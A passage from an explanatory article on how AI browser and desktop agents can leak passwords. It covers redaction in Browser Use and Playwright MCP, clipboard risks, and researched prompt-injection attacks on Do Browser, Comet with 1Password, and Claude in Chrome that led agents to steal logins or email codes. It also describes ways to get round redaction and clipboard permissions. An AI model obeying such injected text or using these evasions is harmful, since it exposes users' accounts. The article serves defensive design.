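Both versions of the library have this problem. Software can easily find a known password in text and replace it, but a screenshot is made of pixels, which Browser Use doesn't redact. Software could cover the box it has just filled, but the page can repeat the password somewhere else.

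In the first design, Browser Use advised developers to turn off screenshots when they used secrets. That prevents this leak, but the agent then can't see images, layout or anything else missing from the page's text. It also doesn't stop scripts from reading the field. In version 1.0, the agent has a function called `js()` that runs JavaScript in the page and can read whatever the field contains.

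After a task ends, version 1.0 by default also sends the last few screenshots and the final page to the same model, so that it can judge whether the run succeeded. The library redacts the text of this request but not the images. If a login fails and leaves a secret visible on the final page, the judging step sends the provider another picture of it.

People can also see it through the live view in Browser Use's cloud browsers. Anyone with the link can watch the agent type and control the browser. Zunic notes that the library prints this link to the program's error output by default. Many companies collect that output in their logs, so anyone who can read the logs could open the live view while the browser is running.

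Browserless, another hosted browser service, takes a stricter approach. Its *Changelog/July 2026* (2026) describes a login feature that retrieves a password from 1Password on Browserless' own servers, types it into the page, and then locks the session so that nobody can take a screenshot of the password or read it back. This would prevent leaks through both screenshots and scripts, provided the lock lasts until the password has left the page. The agent also can't see why a login has failed while the session is locked, so the service has to clear the field before it lets the agent look again.

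## Playwright MCP: removing secrets from what the agent reads back

Playwright MCP is a Microsoft tool that lets a language model operate a browser. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor support the standard. Like Browser Use, Playwright MCP lets the model type a placeholder where a password should go. It also redacts known secrets from the responses it sends to the model.

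Playwright MCP has a lot of output to search for secrets. The model works mainly from accessibility snapshots, and every tool that interacts with the page returns a new one, according to Playwright's *Snapshots*. In an example from Playwright, the model types "Buy groceries" into a to-do list, and the result of that call contains the new entry. A membership number typed into an ordinary text box could come back the same way. Other tools, also on by default, return screenshots, console messages and the details of a network request, and one runs JavaScript in the page.

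### The secrets file

The developer keeps the secrets in a text file, with one name and value per line. For the electricity supplier, a line might read `PASSWORD=Plum&Tin=482`. When the model types the placeholder for `PASSWORD`, Playwright enters the real value in the page. It then masks any `Plum&Tin=482` it finds in the text it is about to return.

In Playwright's *Configuration*, Microsoft calls this feature "a convenience, not a security boundary". It keeps a password out of the context as long as nobody is trying to put it there. Microsoft does not promise that it will hold against someone trying to get past it, as a security boundary must.

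The file's format supports this, since it has no place for a web address and nothing ties the supplier's password to the supplier's website. The attack on Browser Use's placeholders depended on the same gap. A developer can restrict which origins the browser may contact, but Microsoft warns that the restriction doesn't affect redirects and that people can deliberately bypass it.

The secrets file is another weak point because it holds the passwords in plain text. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how such files can leak through a flaw in unrelated software that lets an attacker read files, through other users of a shared machine, or through automatic cloud backups. More simply, a coding assistant could read the file directly. Microsoft's example puts it in the current directory, which is often the project folder the assistant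 is working on. If the assistant opens the file with its own file-reading tool, Playwright never handles the text and can't redact it.

A guide to Playwright MCP on Mintlify advises developers to store sensitive files outside that folder. It also recommends a saved login state as more secure than the secrets file. A comment in Microsoft's 2025 source code, reproduced by Glama, made the same recommendation. As with Browser Use's saved cookies, developers then need to protect the session instead of the password, and Playwright has optional tools that list cookies for the model.

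### The console logs

Websites can write messages to the browser's console, a log meant for their developers. Playwright collects these messages. Playwright's *Console* explains that the model can ask for them as text or have them saved to a file, and that other responses include a line pointing to new entries. If the supplier's programmers left in debugging code that prints the login form's contents when a customer submits it, the password would be in the console log, even though the agent and the form both worked as intended.

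Until late June 2026, Playwright did not redact secrets in its saved console logs. Version 0.0.77 fixed this, with the release note "Redact secrets in console log artifacts" (NewReleases, *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.77*). Microsoft made the same change to the command-line version (NewReleases, *github microsoft/playwright-cli v0.1.15*). That version is aimed at coding agents, which can usually open saved files.

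*Playwright MCP and CLI now redact secrets from console logs*, by Bug0, a company that sells software testing, claims that the console tool had been returning secrets directly to the model. The release notes don't confirm this, because they mention only "artifacts", meaning saved files. Either way, the redaction that developers had set up didn't cover one of the outputs.

This mistake is easy to make because each output needs its own check. Playwriter, a separate browser tool, automatically printed the result of any code the model ran. When the result was a network response, the printout included the program's environment variables, where developers often keep API keys. NewReleases' *github remorses/playwriter playwriter@0.0.103* describes the fix, which prints a short summary instead.

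Bug0 points out that the June change also doesn't cover *traces* (detailed recordings of a browser session) or HAR files (recordings of network traffic). Both can contain complete requests, including the one that submits the password. A developer who attaches a trace to a public bug report could publish the login.

### Debug output in agent skills

Debug output is a common way for agents to receive secrets by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* measured this in *skills*, add-on packages that combine written instructions for the model with scripts it can run. The researchers took a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on a marketplace called SkillsMP, and narrowed it down in three steps:

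1. They searched the instructions and code for words and patterns associated with credentials, then for places where a skill might send, log or store one. This left 3,156 skills.
2. They ran each of these in an isolated container with Claude Code and fake credentials. Every fake credential carried a marker that identified the skill. Each skill ran three times on its normal task and three times with hostile text in the material it processed, and 1,427 behaved suspiciously at least once.
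3. Three of the researchers reviewed all 1,427 and confirmed leaks in 520. They judged 437 of these skills careless and 83 malicious.

Debug logging caused 1,007 (73.5%) of the 1,371 vulnerabilities in the careless skills. A programmer adds a line that prints a token to check that the login works, then forgets to remove it. In ordinary software, the token appears in a terminal window, but an agent framework captures whatever a script prints and adds it to the model's context.

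One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens. The researchers note that an attacker could steal both by asking the agent to show them. They confirmed the leak in their sandbox with a prompt injection.

The 73.5% is a share of the vulnerabilities in careless skills. Of all the skills sampled, the researchers found this problem in 352, or about 2%. The code search may have favoured this problem because it looked specifically for logging calls, along with network requests and file writes. But it could miss a secret that the code copied to another variable before printing it, so the true number of leaks may be higher.

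A secrets file would not have helped with the Google tokens, because Google issues them during login and the developer can't list them in advance. The study recommends that agent frameworks look for recognizable credential patterns in printed output before it reaches the model. That can work for many API keys, which have standard prefixes such as "AKIA" for Amazon's cloud service. It doesn't work for passwords, which can look like anything, so a redactor needs both a list of known values and a set of patterns.

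### One password in several forms

A redactor that searches for the exact text of a known password can miss it when it appears in another form. The table lists forms of the supplier's invented password that software could easily produce.

| Form | Text | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| As typed | `Plum&Tin=482` | A page that displays it |
| URL-encoded | `Plum%26Tin%3D482` | A submitted login form |
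| Base64 | `UGx1bSZUaW49NDgy` | A program that encodes data before sending it |
| Base64 with the username `ana` | `YW5hOlBsdW0mVGluPTQ4Mg==` | A header used for simple web logins |
| Reversed | `284=niT&mulP` | A script written to avoid redaction |

An exact search finds only the first. The URL-encoded form can appear without an attacker, because browsers separate form fields with `&` and `=` and so must encode those characters in a password. An agent that inspects its own login request to find out why the login failed could receive the password this way. URL encoding leaves letters and digits unchanged, so the search would catch a password made only of those, but it can miss a stronger-looking password that includes symbols.

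Base64 encodes ordinary text in groups of three characters, turning each group into four. Putting `ana:` in front of the password splits the password into different groups, so the two base64 strings in the table have little in common. A redactor that looked only for `UGx1bSZUaW49NDgy` would miss the password in the login header.

Microsoft promises only to redact matching plain text. Browser Use's current version covers much more and would catch every case in the table. The forms it lists are the value as typed, in upper or lower case, reversed, in base64 (including inside a longer base64 string), in hexadecimal, URL-encoded, and escaped for HTML, JSON or Python. The library replaces each match with a marker that contains the secret's name.

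It also applies this search to a long list of outputs, though not to all of them.

| Output | Does Browser Use redact it? |
|---|---|
| Results that the model's Python code returns, and the library's saved copies | Yes |
| Results and retry messages from the developer's own tools | Yes |
| The task and later instructions | Yes, before the model receives them |
| The final answer, errors and message history | Yes |
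| Files saved with the library's `checkpoint()` function | Yes |
| Text sent to the model that judges the run, and its verdict | Yes |
| Files that the model's code writes in any other way | No |
| Screenshots, including those sent to the judge | No |
| The live view of a cloud browser | No |

Redacting the task is a useful addition because a developer may save a password properly and then absent-mindedly paste it into the instructions. Without redaction, the password would go to the provider.

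Still, no list of encodings can be complete. The model's code could read the password field with `js()` and return the first six characters, then the other six. It could also put a space after every character, or return each character's numeric code (80, 108, 117 and so on). A model following a hostile instruction could use any of these methods. Redaction is much better at catching accidental leaks than theft, because ordinary software mostly uses a few standard encodings.

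### Why short secrets are harder to hide

Redaction protects short secrets poorly, whichever encodings it covers. The argument below is reasoning about how redactors behave, not a report of an attack.

Suppose the secret is a four-digit PIN, 4829. If a page contains the number 4829 and the model receives a marker in its place, the marker confirms that 4829 is the PIN. Trying one number at a time would take about 5,000 guesses on average, but a web page can list all 10,000 possible codes, from 0000 to 9999. With a space after each, the list has 50,000 characters, which an agent could read in one or a few steps. The only marker would appear between 4828 and 4830, so the agent could infer that the PIN is 4829.

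The page that does this doesn't need to know the PIN. Origin binding wouldn't help, because the software never types the PIN anywhere. The attacker would still have to get the agent to report which number is missing, but that question looks like a harmless puzzle. Browser Use also searches for reversed values, so it would mask 9284 too and leave the attacker with two candidates instead of one.

Masking can also reveal a short secret without an attacker. If the PIN is 2026 and the electricity bill is dated 30 November 2026, the model sees the PIN's name in place of the year and could infer the PIN. Browser Use logs a warning for values under four characters and masks them only where they stand alone, so that a two-digit secret doesn't disrupt every longer number on a page. Neither measure applies to a four-digit PIN.

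The redactor could hide every four-digit number instead, but then the agent couldn't read years or many of the amounts on a bill. A longer secret is a better fix. Twelve random characters, drawn from the 94 on a standard keyboard excluding the space, allow 94^12 combinations, or about 4.8 × 10^23, which is far too many for a page to list. But a page could list the 10,000 most common passwords, so a long password that many people use would be no safer than the PIN.

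### Screenshots

Like Browser Use, AskUI's agent tool uses placeholders but leaves screenshots unredacted. AskUI warns that a value typed into a visible field appears in them. The *inline data redaction* in Amazon WorkSpaces Secure Browser similarly excludes text inside images.

The simplest solution is to keep images away from the model, as Browser Use used to recommend. In Playwright MCP, the option `--image-responses=omit` does this, and the model loses less than it would in Browser Use because it works mainly from text snapshots. The tool can still take screenshots, however, and according to Playwright it saves them as files by default. An assistant that can open image files could still look at one.

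Steel, a company that runs browsers for agents, tries to let the model keep its screenshots by hiding only the fields that contain secrets. Steel's *Credentials API* describes a service, still in beta, that stores logins and fills them in without the model requesting them. The agent opens the login page and waits about two seconds. Meanwhile, a script from Steel finds the form and requests a login saved for that origin, which by default must match exactly. The script then fills in the fields, blurs them and submits the form.

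Steel blurs each field it fills "to prevent vision agents from reading PII" (personally identifiable information). This should also protect usernames, which websites don't hide behind dots. But in web programming, blurring a field normally means moving the keyboard cursor out of it, which leaves the text readable. Steel's stated purpose suggests a visual blur, but the company doesn't explain how it works. A developer can check by taking a screenshot of a filled test form before relying on the blur.

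Blurring, in either sense, does not remove the password from the page. Steel advertises the service as a way to log in without exposing credentials to agents or the page, but its script puts the real password into the form field, where other scripts can read it. For one-time codes, Steel, like Browser Use, enters only the current code and never the seed.

Automatic submission limits how long the password stays in the form. Steel's *Keep Login Secrets Out of Browser-Agent Prompts* points out that turning it off lets a person or a program approve the login first. The developer can then stop a login on the wrong page, but the password stays in the form until the login is approved. Asking for approval before filling the form would be safer.

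Steel also warns that it blurs only the values it enters, so developers should treat everything else on the page as potentially sensitive after login. On the login form, erasing the password before the agent looks at the page again prevents both screenshots and scripts from exposing it. 1Password for Claude is designed to do this.

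## The clipboard as a route for passwords

The tools described so far enter passwords into web pages. An agent that operates a whole desktop may also have to sign in to an ordinary program, such as an accounting package, which a browser tool can't reach. Phones let password managers fill in logins inside other apps, but Ctrl.blog's *Your clipboard is only as secure as your device*, an older review of the main operating systems, found nothing comparable on desktop computers. Pasting works in nearly every program, though, and enters a long password in one step.

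Pasting a password from the clipboard can keep it out of the model's tool calls, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading it. Suppose the user's password manager has a Copy button. The agent can click it, click the password box in the accounting package and press Cmd+V, so the tool calls contain only two clicks and a keyboard shortcut. But the agent could just as easily press Cmd+V in a text editor and read the password there.

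### Who can read the clipboard

The clipboard is an area of memory that programs share so that one can read what another has written. This makes it close to the opposite of a write-only store. Ctrl.blog describes the access rules on desktop systems as follows:

| System | Programs that can read the clipboard |
|---|---|
| Windows | Traditional programs at any time, and newer "store" apps while they are in the foreground |
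| macOS | All programs |
| Linux with X11, the older display system | All programs |
| Linux with Wayland, its replacement | The program in the foreground, plus clipboard managers that use special extensions |

*Security*, part of the manual for the clipboard manager CopyQ, also says that other programs can usually read the clipboard without restriction. The foreground rule gives little protection against a desktop agent, because the agent can bring another program to the front.

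A copied password can also remain available after it is pasted. Windows can keep up to 25 copied items for up to twelve hours and synchronize them between devices. According to Ctrl.blog, Microsoft can read the synchronized items, and traditional Windows programs can read the whole history. Apple uses end-to-end encryption for synchronized items, and the copy on the second device expires after two minutes. Apple has since added a clipboard history to macOS. With some synchronization tools, a password copied on a computer can reach whichever app is open on the user's phone.

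The clipboard manager CopyQ automatically stores copied text, and doesn't encrypt it unless the user turns encryption on. It normally shows the current clipboard contents in its window title, in notifications and in the label on its taskbar icon. An agent that works from screenshots could therefore read ordinary copied text without opening the clipboard.

### Setting, pasting and clearing with Agent Desktop

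Agent Desktop is a command-line tool that lets AI agents operate macOS programs through their accessibility trees. One of its examples enters a password in four commands. The first puts the password on the clipboard, the next two click the password box and press Cmd+V, and the last clears the clipboard.

In this example the model writes the literal password in the first command, so the password is already in the context. Agent Desktop also shows how to copy a file's contents to the clipboard, and a developer could use that method for a password. The model would write only the file's name, and the shell (the program that runs typed commands) would insert the contents. The tool's reply reports success and doesn't repeat the text. The table compares the two methods.

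| Step | Password written in the command | Password taken from a file |
|---|---|---|
| `clipboard-set` | The model knows the password | The model doesn't know it, but can get it with `clipboard-get` |
| `click @e5` | The model knows it | The model can still get it with `clipboard-get` |
| `press cmd+v` | The model knows it | The model can read the clipboard, or paste again into a visible box |
| `clipboard-clear` | The model still knows it, because the first command stays in the context | `clipboard-get` returns nothing, but the file and any clipboard history remain |

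The `clipboard-get` command returns the clipboard's current text to whoever runs it. All three clipboard commands need the same macOS accessibility permission, so granting it to allow writing also allows reading. The agent can usually also read the file directly, as with Playwright's secrets file.

Clearing the clipboard is still worthwhile because it keeps programs that check it later from reading the password and prevents the user from accidentally pasting it into a chat. Agent Desktop says that cleared contents can't be recovered, but also that clearing doesn't affect the histories kept by programs such as Alfred and Paste. The second point matters more for a password, because a copy may remain in those histories.

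The read command creates a risk even when the agent's task involves no login. Agent Desktop gives an example loop that checks the clipboard every second and prints anything new. If an agent ran it while the user copied a banking password, the loop could print the password into the agent's context.

### Markers that ask other programs to ignore a password

A program can put the same item on the clipboard in several formats, such as formatted text and plain text, and the receiving program chooses one. Password managers use this to attach a marker, an extra format that labels the item as secret. Ctrl.blog and CopyQ list the main markers.

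| System | Marker | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | `org.nspasteboard.ConcealedType` | Clipboard managers should not record the item |
| macOS | `NSPasteboard.ContentsOptions.currentHostOnly` | The item should stay on this device |
| Windows | `ExcludeClipboardContentFromMonitorProcessing` | The item should stay out of history and synchronization |
| Windows | `CanIncludeInClipboardHistory`, set to 0 | The item should stay out of the history |
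| Windows | `CanUploadToCloudClipboard`, set to 0 | The item should not go to other devices |
| Linux (KDE) | `x-kde-passwordManagerHint`, set to `secret` | The item should stay out of the history |

Well-behaved programs mostly honor the marker. Ctrl.blog tested 22 clipboard managers and password managers on macOS, and all of them supported the convention for concealed items, although Apple doesn't endorse it. Windows has its own clipboard history, which Microsoft built to check for the marker.

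Programs can still read marked items, though. CopyQ discards them by default, but a user can override this with a one-line script that stores them all. The script works only because the operating system lets CopyQ read a password whether or not it is marked. A malicious program can read it too, and can use the markers to identify the items worth stealing.

The program that copies the password must also add the marker. Ctrl.blog found that programs often excluded text copied with their own Copy button but not text copied with a keyboard shortcut or from a menu. An agent that selects a password and presses Cmd+C may therefore leave a copy in the clipboard history, even if clicking the button would not. Agent Desktop writes only plain text to the clipboard and documents no option for adding a marker, so nothing marks the password for clipboard managers to skip.

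### Clearing that leaves a copy behind

Password managers usually clear the clipboard after a delay. In July 2026, Roshani Kumari added this feature to KeepSecret, a password application from KDE, which makes a Linux desktop. *Week 6* (Kumari, 2026) describes two problems that a simple clear command would not have solved.

On X11, the standard clear function brings back the previous clipboard entry. If the user copied two passwords in a row, clearing the second could restore the first. KeepSecret instead overwrites the clipboard with an empty string after 30 seconds and when the user quits the program.

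The other problem was Klipper, KDE's clipboard manager, which could still have the password in its history after the clipboard was cleared. Kumari solved this by adding the KDE marker when the password is copied, so Klipper never records it. A marker added during clearing would be too late, because the password would already be in the history. The KeePassXC password manager had used the same method earlier.

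Thirty seconds is a reasonable time for a person to find the right box and paste, but it is also plenty of time for an agent to paste the password somewhere else or run a command that reads the clipboard. A program that clears the clipboard on exit may fail to do so if it crashes.

macOS has several clipboards, and clearing one doesn't necessarily clear the others. Baz (2026), in *Drag and drop failing to clear drag clipboard on macOS*, reported such a case on 1Password's user forum in April. Baz had been dragging passwords out of 1Password as a safer alternative to copying them. macOS keeps dragged items on a separate drag clipboard, which Baz watched with a viewer from Apple's developer tools. After a drop into the text editor BBEdit, the password disappeared from it. After a drop into Firefox, Chrome or Safari, it stayed.

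1Password's 90-second timeout cleared the drag clipboard, but the command Baz normally used to empty the clipboard immediately cleared only the general one. Baz guessed that some programs don't notify 1Password when the drop has finished. Staff requested and received a screen recording, but the thread ends without a diagnosis. This is one user's report about macOS 26.4.1 and 1Password 8.12.10, and Baz got inconsistent results when cancelling a drag. Still, it is a good reason to test every clipboard a tool might use, especially since many desktop agents can drag as well as click.

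### What agents' clipboard permissions cover

Anthropic's Claude Code can operate programs on a Mac. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the user approves each program for the session, and the approval prompt lists any extra permissions, "such as clipboard access". Anthropic doesn't document separate permissions for reading the clipboard and writing to it. It describes the same per-program approvals for its desktop app but doesn't mention the clipboard in that context.

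Through this feature, Claude can look at browsers and click in terminals, but it can't type in either. It therefore can't paste a password into a web page this way, though it can paste one into most other programs once the user approves them. Claude Code can also run shell commands through a separate tool, and the macOS command `pbpaste` prints the clipboard. If the shell tool allows that command, Claude could read the clipboard even when the user has refused clipboard access in the prompt.

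In *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a guide to the same ability in its agent for office work, Anthropic says it trains Claude to avoid entering sensitive data, but that this training isn't an absolute barrier. There is also no sandbox between Claude and the programs it operates, and Anthropic warns that computer use lacks the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools.

According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, its coding agent, Codex, can also interact with "clipboard state in the target app". Users approve one program at a time, and OpenAI describes no separate permission for the clipboard. Limiting Codex to one program doesn't limit what it can paste there, because the clipboard may contain something the user copied from another program. OpenAI advises against tasks that need secrets unless the user is present and can approve each step.

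Glama's *macos-computer-use-mcp*, a third-party tool, requires a `clipboardRead` grant to read the clipboard and a separate `clipboardWrite` grant to write to it. But neither grant controls the ordinary paste shortcut, so an agent without permission to read can press Cmd+V in any program the user has approved, then take a screenshot.

The same trick works without a clipboard function. Anthropic's computer use tool for developers has 17 actions, and none reads or writes the clipboard directly. The model can still click in a text editor, press Ctrl+V and zoom in on the result. It can request all three actions in one turn, so Anthropic says developers who want human confirmation for important actions should check each action before it runs.

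Separate read and write permissions therefore don't fit passwords very well. An agent that writes a password to the clipboard usually has to know it already. The agent needs permission to trigger a paste without permission to read or write the clipboard, and the paste has to go somewhere the agent can't read.

Browsers generally let a web page call the clipboard-reading function only over a secure connection and with the user's agreement. Chrome asks for permission, while Firefox and Safari show a small Paste button. Writing to the clipboard usually requires only a recent click or key press. The restrictions on reading don't apply when someone pastes into the page, because the browser treats the paste as consent and gives the text to the page. A hostile page could therefore tell an agent to press Ctrl+V as part of a fake identity check. If the user had recently copied a password, the page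 would receive it even though the agent had not read it. Separate read and write permissions for the agent would not prevent this.

### A paste-only design

Software that can fill a field directly, as 1Password for Claude does, does not need the clipboard. Some desktop programs do not allow direct filling, but a stricter form of pasting is possible for them. The design below combines separate techniques and does not describe an existing product.

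1. The model asks for a secret by name and selects a field. It never supplies the text.
2. A separate program, whose memory and files the agent can't read, suspends the agent's other tools. These include clipboard functions, keyboard shortcuts, dragging, screenshots and the shell.
3. The program checks that the right application is in front and that the selected field hides its contents. For a web page, it also gets the origin from the browser.
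4. It saves the old clipboard contents and writes the password, with markers that ask other software not to record or synchronize it.
5. It checks the target again, in case a pop-up window has moved the keyboard focus, and sends the paste shortcut itself.
6. As soon as the field has received the text, it overwrites the clipboard and confirms that the password is gone.
7. It submits the login. If the login fails, it empties the field. Only then does it restore the old clipboard contents and return the tools to the agent.

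Part of this already exists. Simular, a company that makes desktop agents, documents a function called `pasteText()` that saves the current clipboard, writes new text, verifies it, pastes it and restores the old contents. But the caller has to supply the text, and another function in the same group reads the clipboard, so `pasteText()` would need the other steps before it could keep a password from the agent.

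Step 6 can happen too early, because the target application normally fetches the text when it processes the paste shortcut, which may be slightly after the software sends the shortcut. If the software has already overwritten the clipboard by then, the application pastes nothing. It may also have restored the old contents, in which case the application may paste those into the login form, and they could be private too. Waiting for the field to change is safer than waiting for a fixed time.

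The check on the field matters because a box that displays its text exposes the password to screenshots, as with Browser Use. The agent can also select and copy text from such a box, which most password boxes prevent. If the password is pasted into the wrong box despite the checks, the software has to erase it before giving the agent its tools back. Erasing it may not remove every copy, because some applications save drafts or an undo history.

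The design can hide the password from the agent, but not from other software on the computer. A program that checks the clipboard once a second would have about a one-in-five chance of catching a password that stayed there for 0.2 seconds, and would almost certainly catch one that stayed for 30 seconds. Malware that checked every few milliseconds would usually catch both.

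## Do Browser and Comet: stored passwords taken through the agent

An agent can expose a password even if the user keeps it out of the chat and every configuration file, because the browser may already have it. Browsers save passwords and fill them into login forms, and password managers offer extensions that do the same. An agent working in the user's own browser can use much of what the user can. In two demonstrations, researchers used hostile text to make such an agent reveal passwords that the user had never given it.

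### A comment on a travel website

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested four browser agents. They built a travel website called City-Explorer, where visitors could post comments, and posted hostile ones. They gave the agents harmless tasks, such as summarizing the page. The attacker in this study can only place text or images where the agent will come across them, and can't run code on the user's computer or change the user's request.

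These comments were disguised as advice on doing the task better, a technique the researchers call *task-aligned injection*, whereas most prompt injections tell the model to ignore its instructions. An agent with a loosely worded task has to plan its own steps, so it can easily mistake such advice for part of the job.

The four agents started with very different access to the user's logins.

| Agent | Where it runs | Logins within its reach |
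|---|---|---|
| Do Browser | An extension in the user's own browser | Signed-in accounts, and saved passwords that the browser fills in |
| Browser Use | A fresh browser on the user's computer | Only logins supplied or used during the task |
| OpenOperator | A remote browser that keeps nothing between sessions | None at the start |
| OpenAI Operator | A remote browser that can keep some data between sessions | Logins the user entered earlier |

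The password theft targeted Do Browser. A comment directed the agent to a Facebook login form, where the browser had filled in a saved login for a test account. The agent unmasked the password and sent the login to a server the researchers controlled.

This was a single demonstration. The abstract by Shapira and colleagues mentions password leakage in the same sentence as success rates of 80% to 100%, but none of the reported rates is for stealing a password. The rates come from separate trials with Browser Use, 20 for each combination of attack and model, in which the attacks stalled the agent, sent it to another site, took a local file or posted on social media. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old now.

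Under the browser's *same-origin policy*, a script on one website can't read a page from another, so a script on City-Explorer could not have read Facebook's login form. That policy didn't constrain the agent, which could visit both sites and carry the password between them. The browser had apparently worked correctly when it filled a Facebook password into a Facebook form. Origin binding controls where software enters a password, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading the password there and copying it to another site.

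Shapira and colleagues propose, as one defence, a second model that sees only the user's request and the agent's next action. It never reads the web page, so the comment can't influence it directly, and it could flag revealing a Facebook password as a strange step in summarizing a travel page. They didn't test this defence, and it would probably work less well when the task involves signing in to Facebook. They reported the attacks to all four developers. Browser Use replied that protection needs several layers, such as lists of permitted domains and accounts with few privileges.

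### What the dots in a password field hide

The dots in a password field are meant to stop people near the user from reading the password, according to MDN's *&lt;input type="password"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference page for web developers. The field still holds the actual characters, and many websites have a "show password" button that reveals them by changing the field to an ordinary text box.

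An agent that can click can press that button, and one that can run scripts can make the same change on a site without a button, or read the value directly, as with Browser Use's `js()` function. Screenshots and Chromium's accessibility tree therefore hide a password only until something changes the field.

Web developers discussed this problem long before browser agents existed. In a WICG (2015) thread on a forum for proposed web standards, one participant asked whether browsers should keep an autofilled password hidden even when a script changes the field to plain text. Another doubted that this was worth standardizing, because an attacker with access to the user's browser could still get the password in other ways.

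That was a reasonable answer when such an attacker usually had to be sitting at the user's computer. A browser agent has this access so that it can do its tasks, and an attacker can use it by writing instructions that the agent follows.

A write-only design therefore has to block the agent's access to the field while it contains the password. Ordinary autofill doesn't do this. The browser may fill in the password as soon as the page loads, before the agent has asked for anything, and leave it there until someone submits the form.

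### An open vault in Comet

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. In September 2025, Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership that brought 1Password's browser extension to Comet. At the launch, 1Password set out principles, including that raw credentials should never reach the language model and that filling should follow an explicit action by the user. On its forum, 1Password (2025) told customers that there was no special integration exposing additional data. One customer there quoted a marketing email that seemed to promise the agent more freedom, saying that Comet could fill a shopping cart and "use 1Password to securely check out on your behalf".

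Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack in which researchers took over Comet's agent with hostile text. Zenity Labs is the research arm of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The agent opened the user's vault on 1Password's website, where the owner can look up any saved password, so the attack didn't depend on a weakness in how the extension fills passwords.

The attack had four preconditions:

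- The user had installed the 1Password extension in Comet and unlocked it. In the configuration that Zenity Labs tested, it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default.
- The extension signed the user in to 1Password's website automatically, which was also the default.
- Comet's agent was free to open that website.
- The user asked Comet to handle a calendar invitation from the attacker. The invitation looked normal, but its description contained hostile instructions further down. An email, document or web page could have carried them too.

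In the first demonstration, the agent opened the vault, found a saved login and revealed its password. It then sent the username and password to the researchers by opening a web address that contained them. Comet told the user that it had dealt with the meeting.

In the second attack, the agent took over the user's 1Password account. Signing in on a new device requires both the account password and a *Secret Key*, a code that the user's device generates and 1Password can't recover. The agent changed the account password to one the attacker had chosen, then collected the email address and Secret Key from the recovery document that 1Password offers after such a change. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reports that the researchers could steal all the user's passwords. Zenity Labs' demonstration extracted one password directly, and the account takeover would have given the attacker access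 to the rest.

To change the account password, the agent had to enter the current one, which the extension filled in. The agent didn't need to read that password, and the website was the correct one. Taken alone, this step met the requirements of a write-only fill with origin binding, but it helped the attacker take over the account.

1Password's Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, point out that the extension still fills a login only on sites that match the saved address, handles one item at a time, and has no command to export a whole vault. These limits are useful, but they apply only to the extension. Hall and Sen acknowledge that an agent signed in to the 1Password website can view and edit items or change settings, just as the user can. An agent with that access does not need to attack the filling process.

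Zenity Labs supports its account with a recorded demonstration and gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked.

### What the companies changed

Zenity Labs reported the attack to Perplexity and 1Password on 3 November 2025. 1Password responded the next day. On 24 November it concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but said the report had contributed to changes it was planning. In December, 1Password added a setting that lets users turn off automatic sign-in to its website. Perplexity acknowledged the problem on 4 December. 1Password published its advisory on 30 January 2026, Perplexity introduced its measures on 13 February, and Zenity made the attack public on 3 March.

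| Change | Did users have to turn it on? | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password: automatic sign-in can be turned off | Yes | The agent reaches a locked vault |
| 1Password: the extension can ask before filling a login | Yes | A person has to confirm, in a pop-up that Comet's agent can't see |
| Comet: better detection of prompt injection | No | Catches this attack more often, but new wording may get through |
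| Comet: more requests for confirmation | No | The user can refuse, but may approve out of habit |
| Comet: users can block the agent from chosen sites | Yes | Stops the whole attack if 1Password's website is on the list |

Zenity Labs considers the site block the strongest measure because it works regardless of what the agent has read. But users had to know about the risk and add each sensitive site themselves. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* pointed out in March that anyone who didn't change these settings remained exposed.

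Two-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from signing in with the new password and Secret Key, but it would not have protected the individual passwords in the vault, because the agent read them in a session that was already open.

Perplexity also blocked the agent from opening files on the user's computer, this time by default. This matters to anyone who keeps passwords in a file, as Playwright's users do. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* says the company's researchers got past the block twice by writing the file's address differently. Browser Use's domain check had a similar weakness, and a block on sensitive websites would have to withstand similar tricks.

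1Password went further in July 2026 and temporarily disabled the automatic sign-in option. When a customer asked why it had disappeared, in *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing* (hegguardo, 2026), staff replied that the company was adding safeguards and gave no date for its return. The change closed the attack's way into the vault even for users who had never heard of the problem. It doesn't help a user who unlocks the website by hand and then runs an agent in the same browser.

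A different researcher, Guy Fischman, reported another weakness in automatic sign-in. To sign the user in, the extension has to give authentication details to a web page. According to a later 1Password advisory, the extension trusted too many of the company's own web addresses, including some that served marketing content from outside platforms. To exploit this, an attacker would have had to break into one of those platforms, which 1Password says didn't happen. The company cut the list of trusted addresses to those needed for sign-in.

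### Codes sent by email

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on five agentic browsers: Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Edge with Copilot. Most of the new attacks involved purchases, files or messages, but one set against Claude in Chrome took over accounts without stealing a stored password.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a user who asks Claude to summarize recent emails, one of which is hostile. Meanwhile, the attacker starts a sign-in or password reset for the user's account on another service, and that service emails the user a code. The hijacked browser session reads the code in Gmail and passes it to the attacker. The researchers took over Slack, X and Claude accounts this way.

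Even a perfect write-only fill would not have stopped this attack, because it never needed the old password. On many websites, access to the user's email is enough to get into their account. A user who gives an agent a separate browser profile should therefore not sign that profile in to the mailbox that receives codes for those accounts.

Zenity Labs reported the attacks to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. The first report was closed as "informative", and Anthropic ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure program. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the findings as still unpatched in August. Zenity Labs gives no success rate to compare with the low rate from Anthropic's own tests of the extension. Of the five companies, only Google patched everything Zenity reported, according to SC Media.

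### The dispute over whose flaw it was

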